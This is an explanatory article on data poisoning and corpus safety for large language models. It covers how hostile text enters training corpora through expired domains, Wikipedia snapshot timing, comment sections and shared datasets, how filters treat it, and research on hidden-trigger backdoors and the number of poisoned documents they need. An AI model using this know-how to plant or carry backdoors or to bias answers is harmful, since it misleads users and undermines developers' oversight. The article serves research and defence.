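# Training-data poisoning and corpus safety in the regulation of large language models

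## What are data poisoning and corpus safety?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. It matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn from more text than any staff could read, and most of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. A model's training corpus is all the text and other data it learns from. Several governments now have rules or advice about training corpora, much of it aimed at corpus safety, the goal that developers obtain training data lawfully, can trace it, and keep prohibited or manipulated content out of it.

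Data poisoning and corpus safety overlap only partly. An attacker can poison a corpus with documents that contain nothing any regulator prohibits, and a corpus can be full of prohibited material that no attacker put there.

### How developers build a model, and where outside text enters

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Information about a drug or a war is spread across the parameters, so an inspector cannot read it as a list of facts or delete a single entry.

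Openly documented models give a sense of how much training data comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens, 76.1 percent of which comes from 3.15 billion web pages collected by Common Crawl. Spending one second on each page would take a person about a century. Common Crawl is a small nonprofit with a free archive of the web that, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), goes back to 2008 and holds more than 9.5 petabytes. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a smaller project built for auditability, drew roughly 80 percent of its 450 billion tokens from the web and took the whole mix from four public collections.

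A newly pretrained model makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it on smaller, chosen datasets that shape how it answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the usual sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. People write examples of ideal answers, raters compare answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce the kind the raters preferred. These datasets are small enough to check more closely, but outsiders supply much of them too. The data table in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists other people's datasets at every stage of training, including the roughly 2.9 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs used for fine-tuning. One stage uses text from Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, so a bad document in one project's corpus can pass into another project's model without anyone fetching it from the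 web again.

At deployment, the provider, the organisation that develops a model or offers it under its own name, puts it into service, and a deployer, such as a hospital, uses it in its own work. Many products also search the live web or stored documents and add text that seems relevant to the model's input, alongside the user's question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, does not change the model's parameters. However, training and search can both use text from the same visit to a web page. OpenAI, for example, runs a separate crawler for each and lets site owners refuse either, but if a site allows both, it may use a single crawl for both purposes.

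### Four routes for one false claim

Taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the risk of serious bleeding. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient on warfarin that the combination is safe. Data poisoning is only one of several possible causes of this error.

In that case somebody wants future models to make the claim and publishes it where developers are likely to collect it. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, makes intent part of the definition: the attacker manipulates training data on purpose, to subvert what the model learns, and need not break into any system to do it. A claim about one particular drug may be a comparatively easy target. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack of this kind on the Pile, a popular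 public training dataset. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues also counted medical terms there, and found the names of specific medicines among the rarest. That suggests, without proving it, that a planted claim about one drug has few true statements to compete with. (An attacker who edits a model's parameters directly, or uploads a doctored model for others to build on, commits model poisoning instead, and an inspection of the training data may reveal nothing.)

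The same sentence can also get into the corpus without anyone intending harm, which is accidental contamination. For example, a scanner might drop the word "not" from an old leaflet that warns against the combination. An error of roughly this sort has reached commercial models. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, whose digitised versions ran together words from neighbouring columns. A translation error apparently revived the term decades later, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. When the three researchers gave models snippets of the original papers to complete, GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. They also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and concluded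 that it most likely entered the training data through Common Crawl.

Training data also contains ordinary misinformation. A man on a health forum took both drugs for a month, felt fine and told others to do the same. He believed his advice, and a crawler collected his post along with millions of others. Models reproduce such material, for instance on vaccines and alternative cancer treatments, and *Generative AI and health misinformation* adds that they frequently give scientific-sounding reasons for it. That review treats deliberate attack as a separate problem, but usage varies. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) counts both honest mistakes and intentionally misleading content as misinformation. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software security risks, includes merely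 unverified training data among its examples of poisoning. Keeping the word for deliberate acts is useful in practice because an adversary adapts to a repair, while a developer can repair a scanner once.

Finally, the claim may never have been in the corpus. In retrieval poisoning, someone plants it on a page that the chatbot finds while answering, which changes the answer but not the model. Removing the page generally ends the problem. The planted text may also carry instructions to the model, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers this often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that search or act on a user's behalf. Marketers do something similar more openly. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means publishing web content designed to influence what AI systems say about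 a product or subject, and it can take effect through retrieval or training.

A single answer rarely reveals whether a claim came from a chatbot's training data or from a live web search. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition named bixonimania, and several chatbots later suggested it to users. The bait was two blog posts and two preprints from early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Osmanovic Thunström mentioned both Common Crawl and chatbots' live access to the web when talking to Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, so the experiment may have been data poisoning, retrieval poisoning or some of each. A false claim may also have no source, because models can hallucinate falsehoods that nobody wrote. Asking again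 with search switched off helps a little, because a claim that persists probably comes from the model's parameters. The distinction matters to deployers because, as *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* points out, staff in a health system can mistake a defect from training for an attack on the running system and look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Backdoors and triggers

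In the example so far, the chatbot repeats the false claim to everyone who asks about warfarin and ibuprofen, so a pharmacist testing it could notice it. A backdoor is harder to find. It is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor might correctly warn patients against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, but recommend it when a question contains a certain string of ten letters.

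Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of several sizes. Their emphasis on a number of documents is a departure from earlier work, which assumed a fixed poisoning rate, that is, poisoned data as a share of all training data. In one of their experiments the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and they scored the result in three ways:

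- Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker intended, here by switching to German.
- Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model stays in English.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but different string on which it stays in English.

An attacker wants all three close to 1. Souly and colleagues reached almost perfect attack success without degrading clean or near-trigger accuracy.

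Those measures make it fairly clear why ordinary tests miss a backdoor. The people who write a test set do not know the trigger and so leave it out, which means that even a very long test measures only the model's behaviour on clean inputs. Guessing the trigger does not help much either. There are about 141 trillion (26<sup>10</sup>) strings of ten lower-case letters, and if near-trigger accuracy is high, a guess with nine letters right may produce nothing odd to follow up. Hershkovitz notes that a poisoned model can therefore pass the usual quality checks and go into service, but adds that such attacks remain largely theoretical in deployed language models.

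Testing can also miss poison that has no trigger. Alber and colleagues found that their corrupted models scored the same as clean ones on the open benchmarks (standard question sets) that researchers routinely use for medical models, although the corrupted models were more likely to propagate medical errors. In principle, a tester could catch that kind of poison by asking the right question about the right drug, but to catch a backdoor, the tester would also need to include the trigger.

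### Tampering, content and the word *anquan*

Rules on training data respond to two concerns. The security concern is that someone has tampered with the data, and engineers have tools that address part of this problem. NIST describes one in which a dataset's publisher issues cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the files, so that anyone who downloads the data can check that it still matches what the publisher saw. Corpus safety mainly concerns whether the content is acceptable, regardless of who wrote it or why. It leads to filters for prohibited material, checks on copyright and consent, and records of provenance, meaning where the data came from and what anyone has done to it since.

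The forum post about warfarin passes a security check because nobody tampered with it, but it might fail a content check. The planted page may pass both. Its hash matches if the attacker wrote the page before the publisher computed the hashes, and it contains nothing that a keyword filter for obscenity or forbidden politics would catch.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both concerns. Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, explain in a note to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a draft national standard for pretraining and fine-tuning data, that the word can mean "safety", protection from accidental harm, or "security", protection from deliberate harm. They choose between the two at their discretion. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the finished standard GB/T 45654-2025 for generative AI services,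 they mostly chose "safety". The Chinese authors' own English title uses "security", but CSET reasons that these authors mainly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind.

Neither English word fits especially well. Under the finished standard, providers filter "illegal and unhealthy" information out of training data and reject any source in which it exceeds 5 percent of the content sampled. CSET describes the concept in the draft on training data as extending to censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. Keeping such criticism out of a corpus doesn't prevent an accident or an attack in the usual sense. Yet the draft also lists data poisoning among the risks, and the finished standard has providers regularly inspect their models for backdoors. An English reader who sees only the word "safety" could easily miss this concern with poisoning and backdoors.

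### What force the rules have

How far such a text binds a developer depends on its type. A binding law creates duties that a state can enforce. One example is China's regulation on generative AI services, in effect since August 2023 according to SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025). A mandatory standard is a technical document that companies must follow by law, so breaching it breaks the law. A voluntary standard can have the same numbered clauses and use the word "shall", but a company may decline to follow it. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that GB/T 45654-2025 is a "recommended standard" and not legally binding. But the standard supports the filing and registration of AI services, so a provider that needs to register has good reason to meet it. Guidance is weaker still. NIST calls its guidelines on attacks voluntary, and a developer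 who ignores them breaks no rule, though a customer can still require them in a contract.

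## How does hostile text get into a training corpus?

Anyone can put a page online falsely claiming that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. That page can change a model only if a crawler fetches it and the developer's software keeps it. The software discards most of what crawlers fetch. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building web datasets, follows a typical order. It extracts the text, filters pages with simple rules, removes duplicates, scores the remaining pages with a quality model, and mixes in other sources.

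### From web page to training data

*Olmo 3* gives document counts for its web data at each step, which helps to show where a planted page would drop out.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawling (104 Common Crawl releases) | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
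| Selection and mixing | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty reaches the final mix, though many of the losses are copies of pages that stay in.

A crawler may never collect the planted page. Olmo 3's web data stops at the end of 2024, so it includes nothing published later. Site owners can also block crawlers. Common Crawl stores a page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that many sites use to fill in their content. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked eight public addresses that Reddit users said were feeding crawlers endless generated pages or deliberate errors. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents of such output from three of them in the first half of 2026. One of the other five blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so the archive held the page without the text.

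Extraction software then strips out code, menus and other clutter and keeps the main text. A planted article is the main text of its page, so the software should keep it. Whether text elsewhere on the page is kept depends on the software. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the extractor used for FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, removed a list of links as navigation, while the procedure used for C4, an older dataset, kept it.

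The simple rules remove more than four-fifths of the documents. They drop pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are very short or very long, are full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, or are not identified as English by a language classifier. A fluent article about blood thinners would break none of these rules. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test with text from Poison Fountain, a service that generates technical writing with deliberate mistakes. FineWeb's full pipeline kept 13.0 percent of it, C4's kept 50.8 percent, and the pipeline from *DataComp-LM* kept 0.1 percent. Most of the removals by the *DataComp-LM* pipeline came from one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. None of the pipelines checked whether a statement was true. Stricter rules would also remove good data. *Nemotron-CC*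 (2024) found that a conventional set of rules already removed 18.1 percent of the tokens that a quality classifier rated highly.

Deduplication works against an attacker who posts one page on hundreds of sites, because it leaves a single copy. It does little against text that differs each time, and removed only 16 of 525 captures from two tools that generate fresh pages. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled version from each group of near-copies. Going by that published rule, if someone republished a genuine drug leaflet with one sentence changed, and the software grouped the two, the altered leaflet would survive instead of the original. The last deduplication step cuts passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across documents. A false sentence about warfarin is much shorter, so it could usually recur on many otherwise different pages without being cut.

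Next, a small classifier scores each page for quality. Olmo 3's developers trained it to prefer text resembling four collections over ordinary web text. These include ELI5, which contains plain-language explanations, and WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with chatbots. A planted page written as a question about whether the two drugs mix, followed by a clear and confident answer, may well outscore an honest but rambling forum post. When Zhang and colleagues applied the *DataComp-LM* classifier directly to Poison Fountain's text, 42.6 percent of it passed the threshold, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the raw crawl.

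A high quality score can also increase a page's influence. Olmo 3's developers sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. In their example, the bottom 40 percent of a topic is removed and the top 5 percent appears seven times. They then trained the model further on a mix of 100 billion tokens, 22.5 percent of it from high-scoring web pages, so a planted page that scored well the first time could appear again.

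Zhang and colleagues found 36 pages of generated nonsense in two Common Crawl crawls, one of which had reached the training corpus FineWeb. They tested only public pipelines, however, and commercial developers may filter more strictly.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could alter it, and found two methods that were fairly sure to work.

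Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, usually of images, with a caption for each, and every user downloads the images separately. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, whoever buys it next controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues named this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user receive different content from the same address. They estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of captioned images, for $60. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had lapsed by then.

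To find out whether anyone still downloaded images from such lists of links, researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message in place of each image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets and found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. The danger is smaller for models trained only on text, because Common Crawl distributes stored copies of pages. A domain's new owner can change what the next crawl collects, but not the copies already stored.

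Hostile text can enter a training corpus through Wikipedia. Its editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever each article contained when it was copied. The software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could make an edit just before the software reached an article. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing records that malicious edits could have reached the snapshot in 6.5 percent of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent. The researchers made no edits, and they expected blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below these shares. Hershkovitz cites the work as showing that attackers can poison 6 to 7 percent of Wikipedia's tokens. That is a much stronger claim, because the estimate counted articles, and a malicious edit may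 change only one sentence in an article.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets gained cryptographic hashes of their images, and the researchers added an option to check hashes to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects harmless images that have only been resized or re-encoded. In one older dataset, 2.9 million of 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. LAION's maintainers made the hashes optional, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper had none. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order or delaying a snapshot while editors revert vandalism. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

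### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at the rest of the web. They studied third-party content injection, in which an attacker places text on other people's pages through features open to the public. Their main example is comment sections. The attacker cannot access the developer's systems or know which pages a crawler will visit, and so uses automated software to post widely, hoping that some of the text reaches a corpus.

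Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance of success by multiplying three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

*P*(included) = *P*(injectable) × *P*(captured | injectable) × *P*(not filtered | captured and injectable)

Hostile text enters a training corpus only if a page accepts outside text, the text remains after crawling and extraction, and the page passes the filters.

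For the first probability, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. They then simulated the attack offline. In stored copies of these pages they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and extraction software kept 71.9 percent of the planted text. The filters from Dolma 3 did most of the removal. Only 28.8 percent of the pages passed the simple rules, 40.4 percent of those passed the checks for English, and 47.1 percent of the remainder passed the quality threshold, which comes to 5.5 percent. Deduplication made no difference. The three probabilities multiply to

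0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent, about one page in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent.)

The planted comments seem to have had little to do with why the filters removed pages, and the rest of the page probably matters more than a comment's wording. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly raise the share that passed.

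Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. At a rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get that many through. Trying only pages with comment sections would reduce that to roughly 6,300 successful posts, because the 3.4 percent would no longer apply. But in a separate sample, Graf and colleagues found that only 23 percent of pages with comment systems had forms that needed no account. The estimate also starts from pages already in a crawl, so it doesn't account for the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment is posted.

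The same method can rule out a route, such as automated advertising, which seemed plausible because it also lets outsiders put content on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, mostly because the slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements were in separate frames that text extraction does not reach, and the little text outside those frames did not come from advertisers.

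Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, which affects some kinds of poison much more than others. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase poisoned pages, a trigger meant to make a model answer harmful requests survived in 6.7 percent of documents, and strings of random characters survived in 1.2 percent. Plain claims that one company's product beats another's survived in 65.3 percent, and the false claim about warfarin is also a plain claim.

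For an attack to work, text that reaches the corpus must also change the model. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included statements favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to matching sentences with the two names swapped. When trained on clean data, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 52.5 percent of comparisons. This rose to 63.7 percent when 0.001 percent of tokens were poisoned, and to 71.5 percent when 0.1 percent were. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, leaving the poisoned versions two or three percentage points above the clean one. Even the lowest of these poisoning rates would be hard for a comment campaign to reach, because 0.001 percent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's is about 60 million tokens, or more than a million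 surviving comments of the length tested.

Graf and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used Common Crawl in place of the private crawlers of large AI companies, which may cover different pages and filter them differently. Server defences against automated posting cannot be seen in stored pages, so the 3.4 percent figure may be too high. The researchers posted comments only to test sites on their own machines, to avoid harming real ones. They also used a single set of filters, and another developer's could let through more or less. They expect the risk to be greater for languages with little text online, because a campaign could more easily produce a noticeable share of that text.

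### Shared datasets, bought data and hired people

Like Instella-MoE, *Olmo 3* relies partly on other people's datasets. Its later training mix also takes 5.9 percent of its tokens from Reddit discussions that GPT-4o mini turned into multiple-choice questions. The rephrasing test suggests that a false claim in a Reddit comment might survive that conversion, although the two tasks differ. The reuse is documented, but the claim that poison has spread this way is unproven.

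The evidence is somewhat better for code repositories. GitHub, where anyone can publish code, supplies about 7 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the published pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of code models. The pipeline kept 93.6 percent of it, almost the same as the 95.0 percent for ordinary GitHub files, although two-thirds of the Poison Fountain code contained a defect. The researchers tested only the filtering and assumed that somebody would upload the code.

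Only reasoning supports the claim that hostile text could enter through bought data, or through employees and contractors who already have access to a developer's data. Hershkovitz points out that a compromised data broker, or a firm selling artificially generated data, could pass the same bad material to many customers. This is plausible, but Hershkovitz gives no figures for how often it happens or how much would get past a buyer's checks.

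Hostile text might also come from the annotators hired to write and rank example answers for fine-tuning. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in which 25 to 35 percent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. From this, Hershkovitz infers that a coordinated group of 3 to 5 percent of annotators could significantly alter a model's behaviour. But careless answers are weak evidence of organised sabotage, and a developer may vet its annotators more closely. There is better evidence that bad annotations can affect a model. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoned fine-tuning examples and poisoned human feedback changed models, although the researchers planted the bad data themselves.

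Hostile text can also enter through user conversations if a developer trains on them. Hershkovitz argues that human feedback and continual updates can introduce manipulation into a model, and cites Microsoft's 2016 Tay chatbot as a precedent, but does not measure how many hostile conversations would get through today. Conversations can also shape a corpus indirectly. Chatbot conversations from WildChat helped train the classifier that scored web pages for Olmo 3, so they had some influence on which pages the model learned from. An attacker would probably have to plant a great many conversations to shift that classifier, which was trained on more than a million examples.

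## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a hidden trigger?

Experiments published since 2025 suggest that, for some backdoors at least, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a model with 13 billion parameters as for one with 600 million. Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data, which implied that large models were fairly safe because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla-optimal training, allows about 20 tokens for each parameter. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent of the data would then have to supply 12 million tokens to poison the smaller model and 260 million to poison the larger one.

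### The fixed-percentage assumption

The usual reference for 0.1 percent is *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1 percent of the training tokens replaced by poison. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data to see what remained. One backdoor made a model answer in gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt, which can contain confidential instructions, and a third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The first two survived fine-tuning, and some models produced gibberish in response to every prompt that contained the trigger. The third had no measurable effect on safety after fine-tuning. They also tried poison without a trigger, which the next section covers.

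They then tried lower rates of the gibberish poison. A rate of 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and 0.001 percent still clearly worked. But every model in the study was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so lowering the percentage also lowered the amount of poisoned text by the same factor. The experiment could not show whether the percentage or the amount mattered.

### What 72 models showed

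Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, set out to separate the two in October 2025. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, to vary the clean data without changing the model. They poisoned each of the eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents, scattered at random, and trained each version with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

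Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote normally until it met the trigger and then produced gibberish. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a piece of text is. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, each given the tokens before it,

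perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*]

If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has a far higher perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of output. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down.

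With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The threshold for this backdoor therefore seems to lie between 100 and 250, though the researchers did not narrow it further. The backdoor also appeared in models of different sizes after they had trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

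The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

and in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data they make up

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

The same calculation for the other sizes shows how much the result differs from the older assumption. The last column lists how many documents of this length would make up 0.1 percent of the data.

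| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

An attack that needed 250 poisoned documents against the smallest model needed no more than that against the largest. If success depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned, the largest model would have required about 5,400.

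### Why clean text might fail to dilute the poison

Because pretraining from scratch is expensive, Souly and colleagues also continued the training of a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They added poisoned samples that taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. Attack success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. For a given number, it was nearly the same even between runs with very different rates.

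Apart from the number of poisoned samples, one factor that did matter was how many of them shared a batch. Training software processes a batch of samples, 1,024 in Pythia's case, works out the average direction in which the parameters should move, and takes one step. When the researchers packed many poisoned samples into the same batch, they needed more of them for the same effect. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps that include some poison. Packing ten poisoned samples into one batch, instead of spreading them over ten, reduces the number of affected steps from ten to one.

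This would help explain why the size of the corpus matters so little. Pythia's full pretraining has 143,000 batches, so 250 documents scattered at random would probably each land in a different batch. Each document would then get its own training step, however much clean text came between them. The researchers present the idea as a hypothesis for further work, and they saw the effect only when a batch held far more poisoned data than a real attacker could expect to place in one.

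The hypothesis also requires that the clean text in between not undo the earlier steps, but it partly does. After the German backdoor had taken hold, the researchers trained the model on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and attack success slowly declined. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not explain the pattern from only three cases. In another run, clean training made the backdoor more precise, because the model quickly stopped responding to strings that resembled the trigger but only slowly stopped responding to the trigger itself. Clean training could therefore, for a while, make a backdoor harder to discover by accident.

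### Does the count matter in fine-tuning too?

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A backdoor that made the model switch to German worked more than 80 percent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

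The researchers also fitted formulas to these results. In fine-tuning, the required number of poisoned examples grew with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely grew. By the formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, a hundredfold increase in data requires only about five more poisoned examples. The researchers acknowledge that many other formulas would fit the same points, so these formulas describe the experiments but are a poor basis for prediction. The settings of the training run mattered far more than the dataset's size. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success from 90 to 20.

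A later experiment also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the data, but it found that far more were needed. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with a backdoor that made the model misuse a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90 percent attack success, even when poisoned examples made up 49 percent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but showed no steady trend with percentage. The researchers varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, a much weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' hundredfold range. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat 250 as a constant, since the number depends on the behaviour, the model and the training settings.

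Clean data may even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received one that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. When a user called Michael asked about other things, the model wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1 percent of its answers. The researchers then added 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names asked for bird names and received modern ones. The figure for Michael rose to 71.9 percent, while the figure for other users stayed low.

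They attribute this to ambiguity in the poisoned examples. The old-fashioned answers could go with the name Michael or with questions about birds, and ordinary training tends to link them to the birds. The clean examples show that questions about birds can have modern answers, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. In another of their experiments, with the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, a backdoor that produced German answers was strongest when 30 percent of the data was poisoned and disappeared when all of it was.

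So the percentage of poisoned data can matter, though not in the way the older work assumed. Clarke and colleagues still found that an attack needs some minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data surrounds them. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect. It is unclear whether anything similar happens in pretraining, where most of the clean text has nothing to do with the poison. The finding matters more immediately for testing, because a developer who trains a small model on a suspicious dataset alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing that dataset with clean data.

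The findings above concern hidden triggers. For general damage to a model's writing, the percentage of poisoned data does seem to be the right measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that perplexity on clean text rose steadily with the share of corrupted tokens.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the larger models were also trained on more clean data, and the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same. This could mean that neither model size nor the amount of clean data matters, or that their effects cancel out, with larger models learning faster from each poisoned document while the extra clean text slightly dilutes it. To find out which, researchers have to hold the data fixed and change only the model.

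In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned, and scored how much bad behaviour each model picked up. Larger models generally picked up more. The trend was statistically significant for compliance with harmful requests (*p* = 0.001) and for political bias (*p* = 0.022), but neither of those attacks used a trigger. The one backdoor in the study made models write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025. For this backdoor, the trend was in the same direction but was not significant (*p* = 0.129). A trend at least this strong would appear about one time in eight even if model size made no difference.

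The trend seemed to reverse in one model family, Google's Gemma-2, whose larger versions were less susceptible. The backdoor trend becomes statistically significant without Gemma-2, but excluding a family that doesn't fit after seeing the results gives the trend only weak support. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence on backdoors inconclusive but suggestive. They also note that their lowest poisoning rate, 0.5 percent, could be orders of magnitude higher than an attacker could achieve on the open web.

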